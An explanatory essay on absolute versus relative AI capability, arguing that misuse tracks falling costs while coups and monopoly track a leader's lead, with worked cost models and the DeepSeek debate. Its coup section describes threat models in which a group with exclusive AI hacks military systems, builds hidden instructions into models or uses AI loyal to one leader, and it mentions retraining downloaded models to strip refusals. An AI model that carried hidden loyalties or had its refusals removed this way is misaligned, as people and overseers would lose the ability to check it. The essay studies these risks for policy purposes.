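# Absolute and relative AI capability: why misuse and power concentration can depend on different things

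## Two risks and two ways of measuring AI capability

Absolute capability is what an AI system can do, measured against a fixed standard, such as whether it can find a flaw in a given piece of software or pass a given chemistry exam. Relative capability is how much more or less one actor's AI can do than another's at the same time. The difference matters because two of the most discussed dangers of AI, misuse and power concentration, may depend on different kinds of capability. The systems discussed here are general-purpose ones, such as chatbots and the agents built on them, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate computers.

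### Misuse and power concentration

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause serious harm, as distinct from accidents and from cases where an AI system escapes human control. For example, a criminal group might download a model, retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and use it to break into a hospital's computers and hold the patient records for ransom. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but this does not show that the models would help.

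Power concentration means that a small group gains control over a state, a market or the world, and others cannot check that control. For example, the executives of one company might alone control the world's strongest AI system, keep it off the market and use it to get inside the government's networks, while nobody else has a system good enough to detect this. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, so that an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. The paper calls power concentration extreme only if AI gives a few people enough power to disempower most others and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company that only gets very rich from AI would not meet this definition.

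Political concentration happens when a group takes over the institutions that govern. The most abrupt route is a coup, though Stead and Hobbs also include slower ones such as democratic backsliding. Economic concentration happens through markets, when a company becomes the only supplier of something everyone needs, or keeps most of the income that AI generates, and can then dictate terms to its customers and perhaps to governments. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a company or country holds a monopoly on AI for a while and grows until it is much richer than the rest of the world combined. The profile calls such routes quite speculative, and notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output.

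Each form can strengthen the other, since money buys political influence and controlling a government makes it easier to get rich. Assessing them still requires different evidence, because people attempting a coup have to overcome soldiers, police and courts, while a company seeking a monopoly has to overcome other sellers.

Reducing the risk of misuse can also increase the risk of power concentration, and vice versa. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, but acknowledges that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities.

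### Level and lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, measured by a number such as its error on test data, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves continuously as developers put more into training, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance crosses some threshold, and is harder to predict. People who speak of a "dangerous level" of AI usually mean such a threshold. It is absolute because whether a model can talk a novice through a given laboratory procedure, for example, doesn't depend on what other models can do.

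Relative capability can only be measured against a specific rival. A company might be two months ahead of its closest competitor, a year ahead of the best model that anyone can download, and even further ahead of its own country's police. An argument about one of these leads does not carry over to the others. Outsiders also cannot always see the full size of a lead, because the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, includes systems that companies use internally and have not released.

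In some activities, only relative capability matters. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a marginal advantage in speed lets one trader exploit tiny market inefficiencies before others can. The slower system loses even if both are extremely fast. By contrast, a good translation of a letter remains just as readable after a competitor releases a better translator.

A single model release can change one measure without changing the other. Suppose a mid-sized company releases a free, downloadable model that matches what the leader had eighteen months ago. A criminal group that could not afford anything comparable can now do more in absolute terms than before, but the leader's advantage over its nearest rival does not change. Now suppose that this rival launches a paid service as good as the leader's best product, at the same price. The leader loses its advantage, but customers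 who already had access to its product can do nothing new, and the highest level of capability in the world is unchanged.

### What it costs to reach a level

How many people can reach a given level of capability depends largely on its cost, meaning the money needed at a given date to train or run a system that performs that well. During training, a model processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Bengio and colleagues, the most compute-intensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and by late 2025 developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

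Running the finished model costs money too. The developer pays for training once, while whoever operates the model pays for computation with every task. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they respond, have made hard questions more expensive to answer. The difference between training and running costs matters for both risks, because a group that needs help with one attack may need very little computation to run the model, while a company that wants a million AI workers needs a lot, even if it gets the model for free.

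Training to a fixed level gets cheaper for two reasons. Chip makers sell more operations per dollar, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations to reach the same performance. The second kind of gain is an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues chain the two together. An investment of *i* dollars buys *H*(*i*) operations, where *H* stands for the state of the hardware, and *b* operations yield a performance of *A*(*b*), where *A* stands for the state of the algorithms. The performance *p* that a budget can buy is therefore

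*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time. If a dollar buys twice as many operations as before and a new method needs half as many, a given level of performance costs a quarter as much. Researchers also speak of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A developer that halves the operations it needs doubles its effective compute with the same chips. The formula applies to budgets of any size, so the improvement that lets a newcomer afford an old level of performance (the access effect) also lets the leader reach a higher one (the performance effect), as long as both have the new chips and methods.

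People who download a model don't have to pay to train it. An open-weight model is one whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and alter; Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor customers' requests, refuse them or cut a customer off. None of these controls apply to a downloaded model, which a user can retrain to undo its refusals and run unmonitored. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, as Bengio and colleagues stress, because a hosting site can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Open weights let researchers with little money study a model or adapt it to a language that the big developers neglect. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights would have the same freedom as a downloader, probably with a stronger model.

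### Units for a lead

A lead needs a unit as well as a rival, and the four common units do not move together.

One measure is points on a capability index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). In theory, a 10-point step is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. However, developers can tune their models to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

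A lead can also be expressed as a lag, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on another index and finds the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. By this method, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Other closed models had already surpassed GPT-5.4 by then. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

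How many months a lead in points represents depends on the rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch index since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step. A 7-point lead is therefore six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. The gap in months also varies by field. Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones in general capability in early 2026, while its *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities that October.

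A ratio of budgets compares what two developers spend. It is easy to understand, but it measures inputs, and ten times the money usually buys less than ten times the performance. A ratio of task lengths compares outputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a range of tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When the Epoch index came out, Epoch AI estimated that 5 extra points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length.

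The table below follows a hypothetical leader and follower for two years. The leader outspends the follower ten to one throughout, and the follower always has the score the leader had six months earlier. The leader gains 10 points in the first year, the same pace as before, and 20 points in the second, at an even rate. Each 5-point gain doubles the task length.

| | Index: leader / follower | Lead in points | Lag | Ratio of budgets | Task length: leader / follower | Ratio of task lengths |
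|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 / 105 | 5 | 6 months | 10 | 1 hour / 30 minutes | 2 |
| After one year | 120 / 115 | 5 | 6 months | 10 | 4 hours / 2 hours | 2 |
| After two years | 140 / 130 | 10 | 6 months | 10 | 64 hours / 16 hours | 4 |

The lead stays the same throughout when measured in months or budgets. Measured in points, it doubles during the second year, and the leader goes from tasks twice as long as the follower's to tasks four times as long. The difference in task length grows in both years, from half an hour to 2 hours in the first, when the other four measures do not change, and then to 48 hours in the second.

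Which unit to use depends on the question. Measuring the gap in months is useful to a government that wants to know how long it has before a new capability spreads. It is a poor guide to whether the leader could overpower the follower today, because that depends on what each can do now, and six months of progress can add a little capability or a lot.

### The thesis and three challenges to it

Misuse depends on absolute capability, and becomes more likely once the people who would misuse AI can afford a dangerous level of it. Coups and monopoly depend on relative capability, meaning how far the leader is ahead of everyone who might stop it or compete with it. Falling costs can therefore raise the first risk without changing the second, because more people can afford the old level of capability while the leader moves on to a higher one.

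The economic part of this argument comes from Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, which argues that falling costs spread existing capabilities without necessarily eroding the lead of the biggest spenders. The paper does not discuss coups, so the claim that such a lead could help someone seize a state needs other support.

Three views challenge the thesis. The first is that cheaper AI will close the lead, for instance because improvements beyond some level are of little use to the leader. The second is that misuse is a contest between attackers and defenders, so it would depend on relative capability too. The third is that some routes to concentrated power may not require a lead, since a government with the same AI as everyone else also controls the police.

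## The view that misuse follows cost and power concentration follows the lead

Cheaper training preserves the leader's advantage only if it helps the leader at least as much as it helps the developers behind. Supporters of the thesis argue that it does, using a simple model of what developers get for their resources.

### Who gains from greater efficiency

Researchers first made this argument about data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples. They found it only partly correct that small firms would then catch up with companies that own huge datasets.

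In its model, a function *f* converts a quantity of data *d* into a performance *f*(*d*). More data always improves performance, but beyond some point each addition helps less. A gain in data efficiency makes *d* examples as useful as some larger number *g*(*d*) used to be. The performance effect is the resulting rise from *f*(*d*) to *f*(*g*(*d*)) for a developer with *d* examples. The same gain also produces the access effect, in which a developer with fewer than *d* examples can reach the performance that used to require *d*.

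Neither effect changes the ranking of competitors. If two companies can both use the new method, the one with more data still has the better system. Tucker and colleagues conclude that in a pure winner-take-all market, where only being first matters, greater data efficiency does not affect who wins. In other markets it may help the bigger company more. For example, an algorithm that makes users spend 5% more time on a website is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million.

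But the gap between competitors can shrink even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose one company has 100 million examples and another has 1 million. If a new method makes every example worth ten, the ratio is still 100 to 1. If the method instead gives each company the equivalent of 10 million extra examples, for instance because both can reuse what a model learned from some other dataset, the ratio drops to 10 to 1 (110 million against 11 million). Tucker and colleagues allow for both kinds of improvement, but the thesis holds only if efficiency gains are mostly of the first kind, which multiplies the value of the data each company already has.

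Pilz and colleagues apply this reasoning to spending on training compute. They imagine three groups: large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets who don't, and individuals or academics who can afford very little. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain threshold. At first, nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach X first, and for a while they may have a monopoly on whatever it makes possible. With further improvement, the companies with moderate budgets reach X too, and eventually so do individuals.

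By the time X is available to individuals, the large investors have far more advanced capabilities. Heim and Pilz illustrate this with a second, more dangerous capability, Y, which the leader already has when a smaller company first reaches X. Who could misuse X depends on how small a budget is enough to get access to it, while what the leader could do to everyone else depends on Y.

The order of events may differ for specialised tools. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool of that kind, in which case access to it would never have required a large budget.

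### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from efficiency improvements, and that nobody can use an AI model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions is true, and they examine what changes without them in the longer version of their paper.

Large investors' lead is larger than the simple model implies, because they have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their efficiency gains to themselves. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so competitors had to rediscover its methods, hire people who knew them or wait for leaks. Google, Meta and Amazon design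 their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. Pilz and colleagues add that AI good enough to do research on chips and algorithms would give its owner further private improvements.

People also use models that others have trained, by paying for access, downloading open weights or stealing closed ones. A group intent on misuse could train a dangerous model once it can afford to, but it may get one years earlier if somebody publishes or steals the weights.

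### A worked example

To quantify the argument, we need to assume how capability grows with effective compute. A common assumption is that it grows logarithmically, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes the returns to training this way in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

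Suppose that a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. The rate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, who multiply a 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware by a 2.8-fold improvement in algorithms. It is close to Amodei's own guess of about fourfold. A developer that spends *S* dollars on a training run *t* years from now then gets a capability of

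*C* = log(*S* × 3.92ᵗ) = log *S* + 0.593*t*,

where the logarithm is to base 10. One unit of *C* is what a tenfold increase in effective compute adds.

A leader spends $1 billion on each run, which gives it a capability of 9 today. A follower spends $10 million and has a capability of 7. Both gain 0.593 a year, so the lead stays at 2. Suppose the leader's present capability is just enough to cause some serious harm. The cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of 3.92 each year, or about a hundredfold every 3.4 years. The follower can therefore reach it after 3.4 years, and a small group with $100,000 can reach it after 6.7 years.

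In the lower rows of the table, the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year while the others' spending stays constant. This rate also comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who divided the historical fivefold yearly growth in training compute by the improvement in hardware.

| | Now | After 3.4 years | After 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the dangerous level (*C* = 9) | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
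| Capability of the small group | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Capability of the follower | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Capability of the leader, constant spending | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Lead over the follower, constant spending | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability of the leader, growing spending | 9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Lead over the follower, growing spending | 2 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The dangerous level of capability becomes affordable on the same dates whatever the leader does, because those dates depend only on efficiency and on the budgets of the groups trying to reach it. The lead depends only on the ratio of the two budgets. A government could therefore see misuse become possible for thousands of groups while the leader's position grew stronger.

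Spending that grows 3.57-fold a year from $1 billion reaches $73 billion after 3.4 years and $5.3 trillion after 6.7. No company could pay $5.3 trillion for a training run, so the last column is not a forecast. Pilz and colleagues accept that spending can grow exponentially only for a limited time. When that growth stops, the lead stops growing too, but on these assumptions it shrinks only if the follower increases its own budget.

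The lag starts to grow later than the lead does. If both budgets were constant until now, the follower stays 3.4 years behind until the lead has almost doubled, because it is still reaching levels that the leader passed before the leader's spending began to rise. The lag then grows to 5 years by the last column.

Publishing a model's weights makes misuse possible sooner. If the follower releases its model after 3.4 years, the small group gets the dangerous capability then instead of after 6.7 years, provided it can afford to run the model. The leader's advantage over the follower doesn't change, but its advantage over the small group falls, from 4 to 2 if the leader's spending has stayed constant. If the leader published its own newest model, it would have no advantage over anyone able to run that model until it trained a better one.

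The example depends heavily on the logarithm. Pilz and colleagues' general model, which says only that performance rises with investment, guarantees that the bigger spender stays ahead but not that the lead stays the same size. Gundlach and colleagues use a different measure of capability with the same growth rates and conclude that the lead will eventually shrink. Even the pattern in Amodei's illustration can't continue for long, because a $10 billion model would already solve all the coding tasks.

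### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

If the thesis is right, limiting who can reach the frontier may do little to reduce misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two targets a government might try to control. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

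Training the best model takes more compute and money every year, so the developers at the frontier are few and easy to find. A fixed level of capability, by contrast, gets cheaper over time. It may be extremely expensive when it first appears, but according to Toner, what once required a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. The proposal borrows from nuclear non-proliferation, and Toner objects with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the degree of enrichment, keep falling. At first inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment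 plants. Later they would have to watch smaller and smaller quantities, and eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. The cost of training AI has been falling in this way, although nuclear technology has not developed like this.

The comparison explains why Toner rejects indefinite non-proliferation but favours short delays. A delay gives people a chance to prepare by lengthening the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

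Toner calls export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Security features built into the chips could similarly help verify an agreement between the United States and China, even if they would be a poor defence against terrorists.

The same problem affects laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations to reach a dangerous level of capability today, and a law requires safety tests for every model trained with at least that many. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, reaching the same level will take less than a twentieth as many operations after three years, and the law will no longer cover the models it was written for. Lowering the threshold every year would keep them covered, but the law would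 also apply to more and more small developers, like the landowners in Toner's example. A government that only wants to oversee the most advanced developers can raise the threshold every year instead.

A regulator worried about power concentration would need to track the size of the lead as well as the frontier. That requires also knowing what the second-best developer and the government's own experts can do. Toner's essay is about misuse and does not discuss coups.

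### The DeepSeek debate

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it released the previous month and said had cost under $6 million to train. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost about 17% of its market value. Some observers concluded that money and chips now mattered less. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said that R1 called into question the belief that large compute budgets gave American companies a decisive advantage.

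Heim and several others replied by citing the access and performance effects. Heim and Huang argued in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* that the efficiency gains that let DeepSeek reach an existing level of capability with 2,000 chips would probably let other companies build more powerful systems with much larger clusters. In their view, Americans should be glad that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips rather than 200,000 of its newest ones.

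Part of this reply was that V3 may not have been surprisingly cheap. Pilz and Heim's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published by Just Security, estimated that at the usual rate of progress, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should by then have cost around $3 million. DeepSeek had reported $5.6 million for V3. That figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it was misleading to compare it with the hundreds of millions that American executives mentioned.

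Amodei reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. At a fourfold improvement each year, a model as good as the American ones from about a year earlier should cost three to four times less. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, and Amodei estimated that this accounted for a further factor of two. A model that cost about eight times less would therefore have been on trend, and Amodei thought DeepSeek had at best achieved this. The factor of two was his judgement, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the export controls that the essay defends. The estimate in *Just Security* does not depend on that judgement.

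Being on trend shows only that the access effect was working. The claim about the lead also depends on the leaders spending their savings on better models. Amodei argued that they would, because a more intelligent model is so valuable that companies spend more on training when training becomes more efficient. In this account, an innovation that halves the cost of reaching a given level of capability lets every company reach a higher level with a budget that was going to rise anyway.

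DeepSeek itself also fitted the model imperfectly, in ways that favoured the leaders. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that it needed twice as much computing power as its best foreign competitors to get the same results, and that its less efficient use of data doubled this requirement. If so, followers were benefiting less than leaders from progress in algorithms. Heim and Huang also pointed out that DeepSeek had probably needed a lot of computing power to discover its efficient methods, since it had run a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips and reportedly had another of 50,000. Its success was therefore weak evidence that a developer without such resources could do the same.

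Fifteen months later DeepSeek released V4. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the American lead at about seven months. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. Amodei had described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The V3 and V4 estimates use different models and methods, but they don't suggest that a year of cheaper training either closed the gap or greatly widened it.

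This is what the thesis predicts, though other factors could have produced the same result. American export controls were in force throughout and may have held DeepSeek back. US officials also alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled chips, and American companies accused it of copying their models' capabilities by training on the outputs, which would have helped it keep up. The lag alone is not enough to determine how much of it is due to falling costs.

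Chips also matter after training. According to McGuire, DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer its larger V4 model to most customers because it lacked the chips to run it. Heim and Huang had expected limits on computing power to constrain large-scale uses, such as mass surveillance, much more than uses by a single person. A chip shortage can therefore hold back a state or company that wants to run AI at large scale while hardly affecting a criminal who needs only one copy.

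### Why exclusive access could enable a coup

The main argument that a lead in AI would help a group take over a country comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It argues that if everyone had access to such AI, a small group would still find it hard to seize power, because others could keep it in check. The danger it describes comes from one group having much stronger capabilities than everyone else.

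A lead in AI might let a group seize power through hacking. Suppose a country's army relies on autonomous drones and robots. A group with far better AI than anyone else might find weaknesses in many of these systems at once, then take control of some and disable others. It might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest did not intervene. If the army's engineers had equally good AI, they could look for the same weaknesses and repair them. Similarly, if a company had built hidden instructions into its models, an inspector with equally good AI might find them, while one with weaker AI might not.

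A group with exclusive access could also have its AI design new weapons in secret, with no human engineers who might warn the authorities. Or it could use the AI for advice on more traditional methods, such as spreading propaganda and finding gaps in a constitution. In each case, the benefit depends largely on opponents not having the same help. Forethought also describes coups using AI systems loyal to one leader, which need not involve an advantage in capability.

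These arguments are about AI that did not exist when the paper appeared, and they are supported by examples from ordinary coups and computer security. They also complicate the thesis slightly, because absolute capability matters for coups too. A company whose chatbot is far better than all the others cannot overpower an army with it. A lead becomes dangerous only once the leader's systems are good enough at the relevant tasks. After that, the outcome depends on what systems others have.

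### How access might narrow

Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways, the first being a fall in the number of companies or government projects at the frontier. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Frontier training runs were getting more expensive, and the paper cites an estimate that the largest would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. High development costs and a low cost of serving each additional customer are typical of a natural monopoly. A government might also merge the leading projects, for example to keep their work away from terrorists and rival states.

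Automated research could separate the leader from the rest more abruptly. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the first project to use it may improve its systems faster than its competitors can, and the improved systems could then do still better research. Forethought suggests that the leader could prolong its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. Falling costs would not prevent this. Each gain in efficiency would help followers reach the leader's old level, but the leader might be finding most of the gains and keeping them private.

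Access could also narrow inside a project, until only a few executives or officials can use its best systems. In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use models with few safety restrictions, and the public received restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects companies to withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public for a long time, and perhaps from most of their own staff. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted access to be more productive, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Once AI does most of the research, fewer human researchers will need to use the newest models. The people in charge might then hide how good the models are, since no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of systems they used internally.

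This second kind of narrowing changes which lead we should measure. Three companies might be within a month of one another while the executives of each have far better AI than their employees, the courts or the army do. For this reason, Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single frontier project but still serious with several similar ones.

The view also implies different remedies for the two risks. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that none has exclusive access. Keeping them secret protects against misuse, but secrecy is one reason Forethought expects so few people to have access. Sharing them with a legislature and a few independent inspectors would reduce the insiders' advantage without making the capabilities public, as long as no recipient let them leak.

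### What the thesis needs to assume

Misuse depends on absolute capability only if the level needed to cause harm stays fixed. In the worked example, the follower reaches the dangerous level after 3.4 years. If improving defences raised that level by 0.3 units a year, it would take 6.8 years. If the level rose by 0.593 units a year, as fast as the follower improves, the follower would never reach it. Tucker and colleagues made the same point in 2020, writing that the net effect on misuse depends on how much defensive measures improve. The assumption of a fixed level is most plausible for harms that are hard to defend against, even with better AI than the attacker's.

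The claim about power concentration assumes that falling costs do not reduce the lead. This requires that the leader can use the money it saves and that further improvements are still worth having. If the leader's systems approach a performance ceiling, followers can catch up because the leader has little room to improve. The leader must also benefit from new methods at least as much as its followers do. Secret research and private chip designs favor the leader, while published methods, stolen weights and training on a leader's outputs favor the followers.

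Even a lasting lead in AI gives its holder control only if it decides the contest. Such a lead could plausibly decide a contest in algorithmic trading, but it is much less clear that it would decide a coup, in which soldiers and officials also have to be defeated or persuaded. Amodei, who thinks a temporary lead in AI might become a durable one, also argues that China could come to dominate the world even if the United States had equally good AI, because China has a larger industrial base and might devote more of its resources to the military. In that case, the decisive advantage would come from factories and armies, and measuring the lead in AI would not reveal it.

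## The view that cheaper AI will close the lead

The worked example above measured capability by the logarithm of effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a different measure in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They expect "meek" models, trained on a small fixed budget, to end up almost as good as the best ones, even if the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially.

### When the leader's advantage peaks

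Their measure is loss, which is lower for better models. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is high if it gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Loss falls with training compute along a regular curve, for which Gundlach and colleagues use the formula

*L* = 1070 *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7,

where *C* is effective compute in FLOP. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, halves each time compute grows about 90-fold. Each halving removes less than the one before and takes 90 times as much compute.

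Suppose a leader and a follower start with the same budget. At the growth rates of the earlier example, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor *s* = 3.92 a year with no increase in spending. The leader's spending also grows by a factor *g* = 3.57, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The gap between their losses widens at first and then narrows. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the date of the peak:

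*t* = ln[ln(*sg*) / ln *s*] / (0.155 ln *g*).

ln 14 is 1.93 times ln 3.92, and the logarithm of 1.93 is 0.658. Dividing 0.658 by 0.155 × ln 3.57, which is 0.197, gives 3.3 years. The starting budget affects the size of the gap but not this date. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which both developers start with $1,000 and a dollar initially buys 10¹⁷ operations.

| Years | Leader's spending | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
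|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

After ten years the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower but has only about 0.01 of reducible loss left. The follower still has 0.10 and keeps reducing it with better chips and algorithms. If the ratio between the two budgets stayed constant, as with the $1 billion and $10 million in the earlier example, the gap in loss would shrink by 19% a year from the start.

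Gundlach and colleagues count time from the last year when the follower's budget was enough to train a leading model. For $1,000, that year was 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, they predict that the lead will peak in the early to mid-2020s. The date is sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to nine or ten years after the starting year.

### Whether a small gap in loss matters

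A small difference in loss might correspond to a large difference in how useful a model is to its users. Gundlach and colleagues therefore translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the leader pulls ahead on the steep part and the follower catches up near the top. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

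They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. This is about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, which, using the figures in the table, gives 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so by this measure the two models are still fairly easy to tell apart after a decade.

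In some applications, further improvement has little value. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The application itself can also limit how useful improvement is. If a voice-controlled device accepts only a fixed list of commands, recognising rarer words doesn't make it more useful. Once the leader reaches such a limit, efficiency gains help only the developers still below it.

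A leader that loses its technical advantage this way may still keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues mention that its products could be hard to switch away from and that its early profits could pay for economies of scale. The leader might also own more chips, which would let it run more copies of an equally good model.

The formula for loss also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so human text need not limit what it learns. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds in that case. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that frontier developers do a substantial part of their training this way, so this is now a large exception. Gundlach and colleagues also make an exception for contests, where an opponent can search for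 situations that the weaker system handles badly.

### Running a model instead of training one

Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who trains no models and can pay one cent per million tokens to run one. They assume that the effective size of the model this user can run grows ninefold each year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall. Under the scaling law they use, a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times more training compute.

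The user therefore catches up quickly. A ninefold increase in model size corresponds to 81 times the training compute, and better training algorithms multiply this by 2.8. The effective compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader, until the user can afford to run the best existing model. This assumes that somebody sells or publishes such a model.

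Price data fit this prediction better than data on training compute do. On a commercial leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores had moved much closer together. To test their formula for training compute, they used parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, which limited them to open-weight models because only those had published counts. The gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing. But the formula itself predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters, which they treat as having left the frontier in 2023, will grow until about 2027, so the data cannot show whether the lead will eventually shrink.

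### Meek and mighty metrics

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that all three researchers co-wrote, shows that whether the gap closes depends on which measure of performance people care about.

They treat a metric as a function *P*(*C*) that converts effective compute into performance. It must be smooth, and it must never fall as compute rises. The follower's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, from the same starting point *C*₀. A metric is meek if

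*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every starting point and every *b* > *a* > 1. Any other such metric is mighty. On a mighty metric the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

A metric is meek if the gap between two developers' scores on it eventually shrinks towards zero. Every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both scores keep rising towards the same value. Examples include an exam marked out of 100 and loss with its sign reversed.

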